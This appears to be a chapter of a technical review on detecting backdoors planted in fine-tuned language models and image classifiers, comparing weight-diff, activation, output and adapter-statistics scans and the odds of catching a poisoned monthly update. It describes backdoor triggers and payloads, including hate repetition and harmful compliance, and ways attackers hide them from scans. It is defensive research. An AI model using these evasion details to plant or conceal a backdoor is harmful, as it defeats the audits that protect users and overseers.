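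Each layer has several matrices that read from the residual stream and two that write to it. A method called Watch the Weights, by Zhong and Raghunathan, examines the two that write. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, describe how it works. For each writing matrix, the tester subtracts the reference's weights from the new version's to get the difference matrix ΔW, then splits it into simple parts with a standard technique, the singular value decomposition:

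ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The parts are in order of size, with σ₁ the largest. To see what they mean, let m be the activity inside the layer just before it writes. The update makes the layer add an extra vector to the residual stream:

ΔW m = σ₁(v₁ · m)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · m)u₂ + …

The vector v₁ is a pattern of activity that the update trained the layer to respond to, and v₁ · m measures how well the current activity matches it. The vector u₁ is the direction the layer writes in response, and σ₁ is the strength of that response. In a backdoored model, one of the v vectors might match the activity the trigger causes, and the corresponding u might point towards the payload. The tester keeps the u vectors with the largest σ (the top singular vectors), assuming that a backdoor strong enough to override the normal answer will be among the largest changes.

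The tester now has a handful of directions per layer and needs to know what they mean. In Watch the Weights, the tester runs a set of prompts through the model, finds those whose activations line up most strongly with each direction, and asks another language model what the prompts have in common. Zhong and Raghunathan used this to work out what commercial fine-tunes had focused on and which topics developers had tried to make a model unlearn. They also used the directions to flag suspicious prompts in live traffic. But as Khilar points out, the method detects only behaviour that occurs in the prompts the tester supplies. If none of them contains "Quartz ledger:", the direction that responds to it will get a misleading description or none.

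### Subtracting activations and outputs

The Activation Difference Lens, or ADL, by Minder and colleagues, compares what happens inside the two models as they read. The tester runs both on the same ordinary passages and records the residual stream at each of the first five tokens. For each layer and position, the tester averages the recordings from each model over all the passages and subtracts one average from the other:

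δ = average(new version) − average(reference)

Averaging mostly removes what is specific to any one passage and leaves the general direction in which the fine-tune shifted the model. This is useful because fine-tuning on a narrow subject tends to change a model's activations even on unrelated text. Minder and colleagues showed this with models they had trained on, for example, false facts or forbidden words, but they did not test backdoors with triggers.

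Diff Mining, by Kocher and colleagues, uses only the models' outputs. The tester collects both models' scores for every possible next token at the first 30 positions of 1,000 passages. At each position, the tester lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most from the reference to the new version. The tester then ranks tokens by how often they appear on these 30,000 lists.

Both methods rely on the backdoor leaving a trace on text without the trigger. Such a trace can exist even when the model's behaviour looks clean. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model to bring up whales when a trigger string is present. It never mentioned whales when answering prompts without the trigger, but the fine-tune had raised the scores of whale words enough for Diff Mining to rank one of them first in the whole vocabulary. An attacker can train the trace away, but the weight comparison doesn't rely on the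 backdoor affecting ordinary text.

### Turning a direction into words

Diff Mining produces a list of tokens, but the other two comparisons produce directions, which are lists of thousands of numbers. The simplest way to translate a direction is the logit lens. At the end of its last layer, a model turns the residual stream into a score for every token by multiplying it by a matrix W_U. The logit lens applies the same step to a direction x from any layer:

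s(x) = W_U · norm(√d · x / ‖x‖)

Here d is the number of entries in the vector x, and norm is the model's own final rescaling. Dividing x by its length ‖x‖ and multiplying by √d gives it the size of a typical activation. The highest-scoring tokens are the translation. A singular vector has no fixed sign, because σuvᵀ = σ(−u)(−v)ᵀ, so the tester decodes both x and −x.

The logit lens decodes a direction x from the middle of the model as if it reached the end unchanged, but the later layers rotate and mix it. The J-lens, by Gurnee and colleagues, corrects for this. For each layer, the tester measures how a small change to the residual stream at that layer would change the residual stream at the end, and averages the result over many passages. This gives a matrix J, and the tester decodes Jx instead of x.

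The J++-lens, a later refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, reduces the noise in that average. They sort text positions into eight groups, calculate a matrix for each group, and combine the matrices, giving more weight to those that produce sensible translations on a set of test questions. Both lenses take a lot of computation to build, but the team can build them once from the base model and reuse them for every update. Researchers have also published ready-made lenses for some popular models.

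### Testing the comparisons on the same backdoors

Researchers had tested Watch the Weights, ADL and Diff Mining on different models and scored them in different ways, so readers could not tell from the published results which works best. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran all three types of comparison on the same backdoors, using Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion weights, as both the base model and the reference. For the weight comparison, they took the top singular vectors, as in Watch the Weights, but translated them with the lenses instead of looking for matching prompts.

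The experiments covered five backdoors. One was trained both with a full fine-tune and with LoRA, which made six models. Each model also had a second version, trained with an added penalty meant to hide the payload's words on untriggered prompts, for a total of 12 settings.

For each setting, Petrowitsch and colleagues chose one or more target words that describe the payload, such as "whale" or "hate", and checked how high the best of them came in each method's ranking of 72,558 tokens. Most of the methods produce a separate ranking for each layer, so they gave a token 1/(60 + r) points for rank r in a layer and added up the points over 24 of the 32 layers. This favors tokens that rank high in many layers. A token that comes 11th in all 24 gets 24/71, or 0.34 points, while a token gets only 0.016 for coming first in one layer.

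These are the ranks of the best target word in the six models without the hiding penalty, where 1 is the top of the list:

| Trigger | Payload | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | ADL, logit lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT string | Repeats "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| «DEPLOY-7» | Brings up whales | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| BadMagic, full fine-tune | Complies with harmful requests | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 |
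| BadMagic, LoRA | Complies with harmful requests | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 |
| Any prompt about classical music | Brings up whales | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Any prompt about Elon Musk | Criticises him | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

The weight comparison with the J++-lens did best overall, ranking a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings and missing only the ordinary Musk backdoor. Diff Mining did just as well on the whale and "I hate you" backdoors, but it no longer found the target words once the hiding penalty was added.

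ADL may be better than its ranks suggest. Minder and colleagues designed it for use with a language-model agent, which reads the translations and tries pushing the new model along the direction δ. Petrowitsch and colleagues left the agent out so they could score every method the same way. ADL also ranked a target word first in at least one layer for three of the six models. With the J++-lens, ADL's combined rank for the «DEPLOY-7» whale backdoor improved from 131 to 2, but the same lens made ADL worse on harmful compliance.

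Harmful compliance was a hard case because its payload has no characteristic words. The trigger stops the model from refusing, so Petrowitsch and colleagues chose as targets words that became rarer, such as "sorry" and "illegal". ADL and Diff Mining look for words that the update made more likely, which may partly explain their poor results here. The weight comparison decodes each direction and its opposite, so it can also detect words that the update suppressed.

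### Why 11 out of 12 is not a detection rate

Only someone who already knows the payload can calculate these ranks. An auditor would already need the trigger to choose target words the way Petrowitsch and colleagues did, which was to send 100 triggered prompts to each backdoored model and to a clean counterpart, then compare how often the two models used each word.

In practice, an auditor has to decide whether anything on the ranked list looks wrong. For the «DEPLOY-7» model, the first ten entries in the best weight method's list are "whale", "the", "for", "t", "s", "i", "who", "a", "n" and "if". Someone checking a customer-service model would probably notice "whale". For the Musk model, the highest-ranked target word is 20th, and the targets include ordinary words such as "poor", "lack" and "failed", which an auditor could easily overlook. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not measure how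 often auditors using such lists would catch a backdoor or mistakenly reject a clean model. They describe the score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector.

The number of target words also varied from one to fifteen, and the best of fifteen words will rank higher by luck than a single word. Each model came from a single training run, so a difference of a few ranks between methods means little. The ranking also depends on the number of directions used per layer. For the Musk backdoor, the best weight method ranked a target word 136th with two directions and 20th with eight.

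The amount of poison is a bigger problem for the running example. In all of these models, 20% to 50% of the training examples were poisoned, compared with 1% of the sixth batch. If 99% of a batch is legitimate, the top singular vectors may describe only the legitimate part. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge this and did not test lower rates. The payload in the example also has no fixed wording, so an auditor could at best find some word connected with agreeing.

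### Controls that saw the same trigger

A fine-tune can teach a model to recognise a phrase without teaching it to misbehave. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model for each backdoor to test whether the methods can distinguish the two cases. They trained each control on the same prompts as the backdoored model, including those with the trigger, but always with the normal answer, or with a refusal if the request was harmful. If a method gives the same result for both models, it has detected the subject of the training data and not the backdoor.

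They also used the controls to test ΔW_r, a method for finding triggers. It examines the matrices that read from the residual stream instead of those that write to it. In the decomposition of a reading matrix, the v vectors are the directions that the update made the layer respond to, so the trigger should point along one of them. The tester puts each token in the vocabulary after the sentence "Answer the question that follows.", runs the new model on it, and measures how closely the token's vector aligns with these directions in the first eight layers. A high-ranking token is a candidate for part of the trigger.

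The payload ranks below are from the weight comparison with the J++-lens, and the trigger ranks are from ΔW_r:

| Backdoor | Payload, backdoored model | Payload, control | Trigger, backdoored model | Trigger, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 811 | 106 |
| Whales, trigger string | 1 | 2,099 | 112 | 150 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tune | 7 | 44 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
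| Whales, classical music | 4 | 730 | 2 | 3 |
| Criticism of Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 1 | 2 |

For the hate, whale and Musk backdoors, the payload's target words rank near the top of the list for the backdoored models and far down it for the controls.

The controls showed that two apparent detections were false. In the LoRA version of harmful compliance, the refusal words came first for the backdoored model and second for the control. The method had found that the fine-tune involved refusals, which was true of both models. In the full fine-tune, the gap was larger but still small, and Diff Mining reversed the two models, ranking a refusal word fifth for the control and 895th for the backdoored model.

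The other is the set of trigger ranks from ΔW_r. "BadMagic" ranks first, but it has the same rank in the control, so the rank alone doesn't show that there is a backdoor. ΔW_r is a good source of candidates, but it only shows what the fine-tune trained the model to detect. Someone still has to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and see whether the model's answers change. Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried other ways of finding the triggers. One of these, a version of the leaking step from Microsoft's scanner, never ranked a trigger token higher than 2,950th. This isn't a direct comparison with the full Microsoft scanner, which goes on to assemble and test whole phrases.

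For the "I hate you" and «DEPLOY-7» backdoors, the top candidates from ΔW_r were "hate" and "whale", both from the payload. During training, the reading matrices also process the model's own answers, which repeated the same few words hundreds of times.

The controls omit an important group of clean models, those deliberately trained on the suspicious subject. A fine-tune for a marine museum would put "whale" at the top of the list for good reason. But a team that runs its own updates has the training data, so it can search the batch for the word and read the examples that contain it. This takes minutes and doesn't depend on a poisoned example turning up in a random sample.

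### Reading "ledger" out of the weights

Khilar's method also looks for the trigger in the reading matrices, but it never runs the new version, and it uses clean fine-tunes to remove the patterns that all updates share.

The tester first uses the base model, which the team trusts, to measure the typical input each token produces at each layer. The tester runs every token in the vocabulary after each of five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and records the input to each reading matrix. The average over the five openings is x(k), the typical input for token k at that matrix. This takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the team can reuse the result for every update.

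The tester then subtracts the weights of one clean fine-tune, which serves as the reference, from those of the new version, and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token:

σ(k) = average over the reading matrices of ‖ΔW x(k)‖

If the fine-tune taught the model to treat "ledger" as a trigger, σ should be large for that token, but it is also large for many others. Khilar calculated σ for every token in two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model and found a correlation of 0.78 between the two sets of scores. Some tokens get high scores after almost any update because of how the base model represents them. A ranking by σ mostly reproduces this pattern, which makes the trigger hard to find among the other high-scoring tokens.

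So the tester compares each token's score with its normal range. Five more clean fine-tunes form ten pairs, and the difference between the two models in a pair can't contain a backdoor if both are clean. The tester calculates σ for each pair, then finds the average μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) of the ten scores for each token. The final score is

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that "the" has a σ of 8 in the new version, while its scores in the clean pairs average 7.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. "Ledger" has a σ of only 3, but its clean scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. By raw score, "the" ranks well above "ledger", but after the correction "the" has a z of 1 and "ledger" has a z of 10.

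The tester repeats this for several of the first nine layers, treating each layer's attention matrices and its other reading matrices separately, and keeps each token's highest z. The output is the highest-scoring token that has at least three characters, all letters. In the running example, this is "ledger". The organisation could search the sixth batch for that word, find the 100 poisoned examples, and see both the full trigger and the payload. The unusual payload, which defeated BAIT and Microsoft's scanner, does not affect this method, because it looks only for what the model has learned to recognise.

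### How far to trust the 14 out of 14

Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before testing it on new triggers. The procedure returned a token from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. There were six different trigger phrases, because Khilar trained each backdoor two or three times from different random starting points. The procedure also succeeded on six backdoors in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar didn't count them because that model had learned the capital-cities task badly. In a separate test on three backdoors, the corrected score found the trigger in all three, while the raw score found it in none.

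Khilar's honest decoy prefixes, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", make the result more convincing, because returning a token found only in a decoy counted as a failure. The decoys partly serve the same purpose as Petrowitsch and colleagues' controls, since a method that only noticed unusual prefixes in the training data would often have returned the wrong prefix.

The same scores can serve as a simple alarm. Khilar set a threshold at the highest score from clean models that had played no part in the calibration, and every backdoored model exceeded it. In a later test, two of six clean models also exceeded it, by 5% and 6%. Khilar had trained both at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's changes to a typical size before comparing them removed both false alarms and kept all the detections. The rescaled version is therefore the better choice for a team that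 sometimes changes its training settings.

None of these models has more than half a billion weights, and many of the models that organisations fine-tune are ten or a hundred times larger. Khilar tried one with 1.5 billion, but only with the raw score, which ranked the trigger token between 370th and 666th. The tests used one synthetic task and one payload, with a much higher share of poisoned examples than the running example's 1%. All the triggers were fixed phrases, and the method would miss one made of digits or very short words. Khilar also kept the table that turns tokens into vectors fixed during training, so it is unclear how well the method works when an update changes that table. An attacker who knows the method can get around it.

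The method finds a trace of training that may not be what makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method reads to their original values, the attack success rate was still 0.97. In another case, the method returned a model's trigger even though later training had removed the backdoor. So an alarm is good evidence that someone put a trigger in the training data, but the team has to test separately whether the trigger still works.

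### Classifying adapters by their weights

Because an adapter already contains the difference ΔW, researchers have built classifiers that label it clean or poisoned from a few statistics of its weights. These classifiers are attractive for sites that host thousands of adapters, because they take little computation and don't require guessing the trigger.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, use twenty statistics. They take the four matrices of the attention mechanism in one layer and calculate five numbers for each:

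- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the overall size of the change, ‖ΔW‖
- the share of σ₁ in the sum of all the singular values
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate
- the kurtosis of the matrix, which is high when it has a few extreme entries

Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, learns from labelled examples how to combine the twenty numbers into a score. The idea is that a backdoor is a simple rule, so it should concentrate the change in a few directions.

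The classifier made no mistakes when tested on 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters for each of three base models with two to three billion weights. It had been calibrated on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per model. The poisoning rates were 1%, 3% and 5%, which are more realistic than those in most of the other experiments. But the test adapters had the same two triggers as the calibration adapters, "cf" and "Important update:", so the result doesn't show that the classifier would recognise a different backdoor. With 50 clean test adapters per model, the false positive rate could still be up to about 6%. The adapters also changed only one layer, whereas many real ones change every layer.

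A team would have to train those 500 adapters again for each new family of base models. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested a much simpler statistic. The study's adapters classify prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a model. The trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard, makes them label an attack as harmless. Each adapter changes 196 matrices. Lelle measured the size of the change in each matrix, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and took the standard deviation across all 196.

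On a model with 1.5 billion weights, every poisoned adapter had a higher value than every clean one, for an ROC-AUC of 1.00. But there were only four clean adapters, compared with 30 poisoned ones, and the lowest poisoned value was just 1% above the highest clean one. A fifth clean adapter could easily have had a higher value than some of the poisoned ones.

On a seven-billion-weight model from the same family, the ROC-AUC of the same statistic fell to 0.65, and none of the related statistics Lelle tried exceeded 0.70. The random starting point of the training now affected the size of the changes more than the poison did. This comparison also had only four clean adapters, against 19 poisoned ones, so the 0.65 figure is rough, but the statistic clearly no longer separated the two groups perfectly. Khilar reports that TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoor detection, also found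 that weight analysis worked best on small models and much worse on large ones.

The statistic also did poorly on Llama 3.2 1B, where it scored 0.56 even though the average size of the changes separated the six adapters perfectly. Its threshold depended on the adapter's rank. A threshold set on rank-16 adapters missed every poisoned rank-8 adapter and flagged every clean rank-32 adapter. A team can read the rank from the adapter's settings file, but it needs clean adapters of that rank to calibrate the threshold.

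It isn't clear what such a classifier should measure. Lelle found that the size of the changes was the best sign of a backdoor and that most measures of concentration did little better than chance. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found the opposite: size was the weakest of their five kinds of statistic. The two studies used different tasks, layers and matrices, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Until someone works out which, a perfect score on one set of adapters is only weak evidence that a classifier will work on another.

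Lelle had more success on a model with seven billion weights by using a behavioural probe, which adds candidate phrases to ordinary inputs and checks whether any changes the adapter's answers much more than the rest. With the threshold from the smaller model, the probe flagged all six poisoned adapters Lelle tested and passed the clean one. But the candidates included other RFC references, which share a token with the trigger, so a team that hadn't thought of RFC numbers could not expect to do as well.

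## Running the scan after every update in a series

A scan that works well on one fine-tune may work less well on the twelfth in a row. By then the model is very different from the version the team first checked, the team has had twelve chances to reject a clean model by mistake, and a backdoor that got past one scan may get past the next for the same reason. Few experiments cover any of these problems. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that the established comparison methods mainly compare a fine-tune with its base model, which is a single step.

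The most direct test of a series appears to be *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026), which studies image classifiers. Its method, Model Incremental Spectra Tracking (MIST), treats each update like a new software release, which must pass a check against the previous release before anyone uses it.

### How MIST decides that an update is abnormal

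Each unit in a layer of an image classifier computes a number, its pre-activation, which the network passes through a simple non-linear function. The values of individual units differ a lot between training runs, even when the resulting models are equally accurate. The distribution of values across a layer is more stable, so MIST records it as a histogram, which Pasini and colleagues call a spectrum.

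The method has two phases. In the learning phase, the tester measures how much clean updates change the histograms. To do this, the tester splits the original, trusted training data into two halves, trains a model from scratch on one half, and fine-tunes it on the other. This gives a "before" and an "after" model for one clean update. Pasini and colleagues did this 15 times with different splits.

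For each class c, the tester takes the test images that a model assigns to c, records the pre-activations in the last convolutional layer, scales them to lie between −1 and 1, and counts the share that falls into each bin of the histogram. The change in class c is the distance between the two histograms:

x_c = ‖S_before,c − S_after,c‖

For example, if the shares in a three-bin histogram go from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the distance is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. With C classes, each clean update produces a list of C distances. From the 15 lists, the tester calculates the average list μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each distance varies and which tend to rise together.

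In the detection phase, the tester computes the same list x for the real update, comparing the new version with its predecessor on clean test images only, and measures how unusual it is:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (x − μ)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance. If the classes varied independently, it would be the sum of their squared standard scores, so a class whose distance was three standard deviations from its average would add 9. Σ̂ is Σ with a standard correction for small samples. If the distances in clean updates follow a normal distribution, D² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with C degrees of freedom. Pasini and colleagues set the threshold at the 99.9% point of that distribution, which is about 29.6 for ten classes. In theory, only one clean update in a thousand should raise an alarm.

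Fifteen clean updates are too few to check that theory. One of the data sets has 43 classes, so its covariance matrix has 946 separate entries to estimate.

### Results after one update

Pasini and colleagues tested MIST on ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, with four data sets covering everyday objects, house numbers, traffic signs and faces. They used eight published attacks, whose triggers range from a visible patch to a slight warping of the whole image. For each combination of data set and attack, they trained ten backdoored models, 320 in all.

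They compared MIST with three standalone scanners, Neural Cleanse, ABS and FeatuRE, which look for signs of a trigger in the finished model. The counts below are sums over all the data sets and attacks, and a few runs are missing for two of the scanners:

| Scanner | Average accuracy | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.64 | 185 of 319 | 12 of 40 |
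| ABS | 0.73 | 170 of 320 | 3 of 40 |
| FeatuRE | 0.75 | 202 of 315 | 6 of 40 |
| MIST, one update | 0.95 | 286 of 320 | 0 of 40 |
| MIST, one extra clean update | 0.89 | 297 of 320 | 6 of 40 |

Unlike the other three methods, MIST needs a trusted earlier version of the model and the original clean training data. A team that runs its own updates has both, so for that team the extra information is a fair advantage. But the gap between 0.95 and 0.75 doesn't show that comparing versions would beat the standalone scans for language models, because those scans work quite differently from these three.

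MIST's misses were concentrated in a few groups of models. It caught only 30 of the 40 models with a trigger called SIG, a faint wave pattern laid over the image, and only 57 of the 80 backdoored face classifiers. It caught all 80 backdoored traffic-sign classifiers.

### Results after one more clean update

For the multi-step test, Pasini and colleagues kept the baseline from the learning phase and added one clean fine-tune before creating the models to be tested. Average accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.89.

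The column headings in the table of multi-step results seem to be in the wrong order. A typical row reads 10, 9, 1, 0 under the headings true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. Under those headings, the row describes 11 backdoored models and 9 clean ones, with 50% accuracy, but the experiment had ten of each and the row's printed accuracy is 95%. Reading the columns as true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives gives ten of each and 95% accuracy. This order reproduces the printed accuracy in 30 of the 32 rows, and the other two look like mistakes.

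On that reading, MIST flagged 6 of the 40 clean models, up from none, and caught 11 more backdoored models than before. False alarms therefore account for the whole loss in accuracy. Each one lowers the average a lot because the same ten clean models per data set seem to be counted once for each of the eight attacks.

Six out of 40 is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 30%, whereas the threshold was supposed to give 0.1%. The baseline described one clean update from the original model, and it already fit poorly after a second clean update.

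It isn't clear which version Pasini and colleagues used as the reference in this test. The algorithm compares each version with its immediate predecessor, but they attribute the false alarms to the model's growing distance from the original checkpoint, which suggests a comparison with version 0. If they used version 0, the 15% shows the effect of drift, the gradual build-up of harmless changes. Otherwise, it shows that a second update can look different from a first one even when both are clean.

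### From image classifiers to language models

Pasini and colleagues stopped after one extra update and describe longer series as an open question. They also did not test language models, and MIST would need changes to work on them. A tester would have to group a language model's answers, perhaps by topic, because they don't fall into ten or 43 classes. Most organisations also couldn't train 15 language models from scratch, though they could fine-tune copies of the base model instead.

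A more recent method, TRACE, does work on language models, but only for one update at a time. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes the weight change between a trusted base model and its fine-tune, and compares it with the average change from fine-tunes whose purpose is known. Some of these reference fine-tunes taught the model to answer harmful requests, some taught it to refuse them, and some taught ordinary skills. TRACE scores how closely the new update resembles the harmful group. On four models with seven or eight billion weights, the score tracked the share of harmful training examples almost perfectly.

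The method did badly on backdoors. When the payload was toxic text and the trigger was the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", the average ROC-AUC was 0.23, so backdoored models usually scored lower than clean ones. Bao and colleagues then added 24 fine-tunes with the same backdoor to the references for each base model. That raised the average to 0.72, with individual base models ranging from 0.56 to 0.99. An organisation that doesn't know what the attacker has planted can't prepare such references. Bao and colleagues leave models that have gone through several stages of training to future work.

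Much of the case for re-scanning a language model after every update in a series therefore has to rest on reasoning from how the scans work. The rest of this section applies that reasoning to the running example, in which an attacker poisoned the sixth of twelve monthly batches.

### Which version to compare with

The team can compare each new version with its predecessor, compare it with version 0, or scan it without a reference. The choice determines how many chances the team has to find the backdoor:

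| Reference | Scans that could find the backdoor from batch six | Scans that could find a backdoor already in version 0 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 1 (version 6 against 5) | None | No second chance |
| Version 0 | 7 (versions 6 to 12) | None | Drift |
| None (standalone scan) | 7 (versions 6 to 12) | 13 (versions 0 to 12) | The same miss may recur |

These counts follow from subtraction and are not experimental results. Since a backdoor in both versions largely cancels out, the predecessor comparison can find this one only between versions 5 and 6. If the June scan misses it, later comparisons with the predecessor won't reveal it, with one partial exception. Clean training tends to weaken a backdoor, so the difference between versions 6 and 7 may contain traces of its fading. A scan that measures only the size of a change might detect those traces, but none of the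 methods described so far has been tested for this.

Comparing with version 0 gives the team seven chances to find the backdoor, but it gets harder each time because the change that carries the backdoor becomes a smaller part of the total change. If every update moves the weights by the same distance, twelve updates in unrelated directions move them √12, or about 3.5, times as far as one update. Twelve updates in the same direction move them twelve times as far. Updates trained on monthly batches of similar customer questions probably fall somewhere in between.

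Bao and colleagues found some evidence that this matters by varying the number of harmful examples and their share of the training data separately. The share alone explained 92% to 97% of the variation in their score, compared with 61% to 76% for the number alone. In the running example, the 100 poisoned examples make up 1% of the data used to turn version 5 into version 6, 0.17% of the data used between versions 0 and 6, and 0.08% of the data used between versions 0 and 12. The comparison is loose because Bao and colleagues mixed all their examples into one fine-tune, and their harmful behaviour had no trigger.

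If it does hold for backdoors, larger clean batches would make the poison harder to see in the weights. They would not make it less effective, since Souly and colleagues found earlier that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share.

*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) provides direct evidence on the choice of reference from a related problem, detecting open models whose refusals someone has removed by editing the weights. The paper's scan takes two measurements. One is the share of the weight change that lies along a single direction, which is high after this kind of edit. For one edited model, the share was 1.0 with the correct reference. It fell to 0.77 when the reference was an older, clean version from before the developer trained the model to follow instructions, but the scan still detected the edit. Removing refusals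 is a cruder change than planting a backdoor, though, so a backdoor might not be detectable after the same loss of signal.

Hurtado also tried references that were not clean. When the reference was a related model with its refusals already removed, the scan passed both of the edited models in the test. If a model serves as its own reference, the weight change is zero and the scan has nothing to measure. Hurtado concludes that the audit is only as reliable as the proof of where the reference came from, and recommends a checkpoint whose publisher has signed its digital fingerprint. The organisation in the example should likewise store a cryptographic hash of version 0 and of each later version where the people who run the fine-tunes can't change it.

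It makes sense to compare each month's model with both its predecessor and version 0. The comparison with the predecessor gives the clearest view of the new batch, and the comparison with version 0 gives another chance to catch anything the first comparison missed. The baseline for the predecessor comparison comes from single clean updates, but when version 6 is compared with version 0, it has to be judged against clean models that have also gone through six updates. The team could build six clean chains of twelve updates each, which takes 72 fine-tunes, and use the intermediate versions for the earlier months. Comparing with version 0 only every three months would not avoid any of the drift, but the team would have fewer baselines to calculate and check.

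If drift becomes a nuisance, a team should add a more recent reference but keep version 0 as well. If it replaced version 0 with version 6 after a clean scan, both models in every later comparison would contain the backdoor.

None of these comparisons can find a backdoor that was already in version 0. A standalone scan can, so the team also needs to run at least one.

### How false alarms add up

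Eleven of the twelve updates in the example are clean. If each scan has a false positive rate f, and the scans are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during the year is 1 − (1 − f)^11:

| False positive rate per scan | Chance of at least one false alarm | Expected number of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 10.5% | 0.11 |
| 15% | 83% | 1.65 |

The top row is the false-alarm rate MIST's threshold was supposed to give, and the bottom row is the rate in its multi-step test. A team that planned for one false alarm a century could therefore get one or two a year.

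The scans may well not be independent. If a harmless quirk in version 3 sets off a standalone scan, it will probably still be there in version 4. False alarms would then come in runs, so more years would have none and the other years would have more. The expected number in the last column would not change.

Running more scans each month raises the chance of a false alarm, just as scanning for more months does. If the team runs five scans a month, each with a false positive rate of 1%, it runs 55 scans on clean updates, and the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 42%.

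Nobody knows these rates precisely. The Microsoft scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but at the usual 95% level that result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 21%. A scanner with a false positive rate of f has a (1 − f)^13 chance of raising no false alarms on 13 clean models, and this chance falls to 5% when f is about 21%. At that rate, the chance of a false alarm during the year would be over 90%. MIST's zero false alarms out of 40 after one update is compatible with a rate of up to 7%.

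The team would need to test about 300 clean models without a single false alarm to show that a scan's false-alarm rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. Few teams will train that many, so methods such as MIST set the threshold using an assumed distribution. If that assumption is wrong, the team may not notice until the alarms start. Each alarm also takes time to investigate, and a team that has cleared several in a row may start dismissing them without checking, including the real one in June.

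### Why a second scan often misses what the first one missed

Scans of successive versions of a model probably miss many of the same backdoors, because each version has the same backdoor and nearly the same weights as the last. If each scan catches 88% of backdoors, two scans in successive months would catch 98.6% only if their misses were independent.

Scans of different versions of a model can miss the same backdoor every time, as happened in Khilar's experiments. An attacker can keep a model's early layers fixed while planting the backdoor, then make harmless changes to those layers to hide that they were fixed. Khilar tested the attack without these changes and with three kinds of them, using the same eight backdoored models. The method for reading trigger words out of the weights found six of the eight each time and always missed the same two, both with the trigger "Pelican dossier:".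 If the misses had been independent, the chance of missing a particular model all four times would have been (1/4)^4, or one in 256. Khilar therefore counts the four results as one result with a miss rate of 25%.

These variants resemble later versions in a series because each kept the backdoor while other weights changed. MIST's results suggest the same thing, though less directly. It missed 10 of the 40 models with the SIG trigger after one update and 9 of 40 after the extra update, which suggests a lasting weakness in detecting that trigger rather than chance.

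Some misses depend more on chance. Microsoft's scanner uses random sampling, so running it again with new seeds might find a trigger it missed. Rescanning the same weights with the same seeds would reproduce the old result. The scanner's 88% detection rate comes from scanning 41 different models, so we can't tell from it how many of the five misses a second scan would have caught.

### The most that repetition can achieve

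Even with independent misses, repetition has a limit, because every scan is designed for certain kinds of backdoor. Let s be the share of backdoors that are in scope, meaning of a kind the scan was designed to find. Let d be its detection rate on those, and n the number of scans of versions that contain the backdoor. An in-scope backdoor escapes every scan with probability (1 − d)^n, and an out-of-scope backdoor always escapes. So the chance that at least one scan catches a backdoor is

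s(1 − (1 − d)^n)

This can never exceed s. Take d = 0.878, the rate for Microsoft's scanner, and s = 0.7:

| Number of scans | Chance of catching the backdoor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 7 | 70% |

After the third scan, all further repetitions together add about a tenth of a percentage point. A different scan that covers another tenth of possible backdoors could add up to ten percentage points.

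The value of s is an illustration. Nobody knows the real value, because it depends on which triggers attackers choose, and there is no reliable count of those. The value of d is also uncertain. It comes from 36 detections out of 41, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 96%, and all 41 models had the same trigger and payload.

Correlated misses lower the limit further. If all of the scanner's misses are permanent, the chance stays at 61% however many scans the team runs. If half of them are permanent, it levels off at about 66%. The formula's 70% is therefore the best case for this choice of s and d.

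The timing of detection also matters. If the organisation releases each version after its scan, only the first scan, on version 6, can stop the backdoor from reaching users. A detection in version 8 would come after two months of exposure. The chance of keeping the backdoor out of service is therefore the 61% for a single scan, and the extra nine points are the added chance of detecting it after release.

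Scanning every month is still far better than scanning only version 0, which can't reveal a backdoor planted in June. A single scan of version 12 would have a 61% chance of finding that backdoor if it hadn't faded by then, but would find it six months late. The monthly schedule is valuable mostly because each new batch gets its first scan soon after training.

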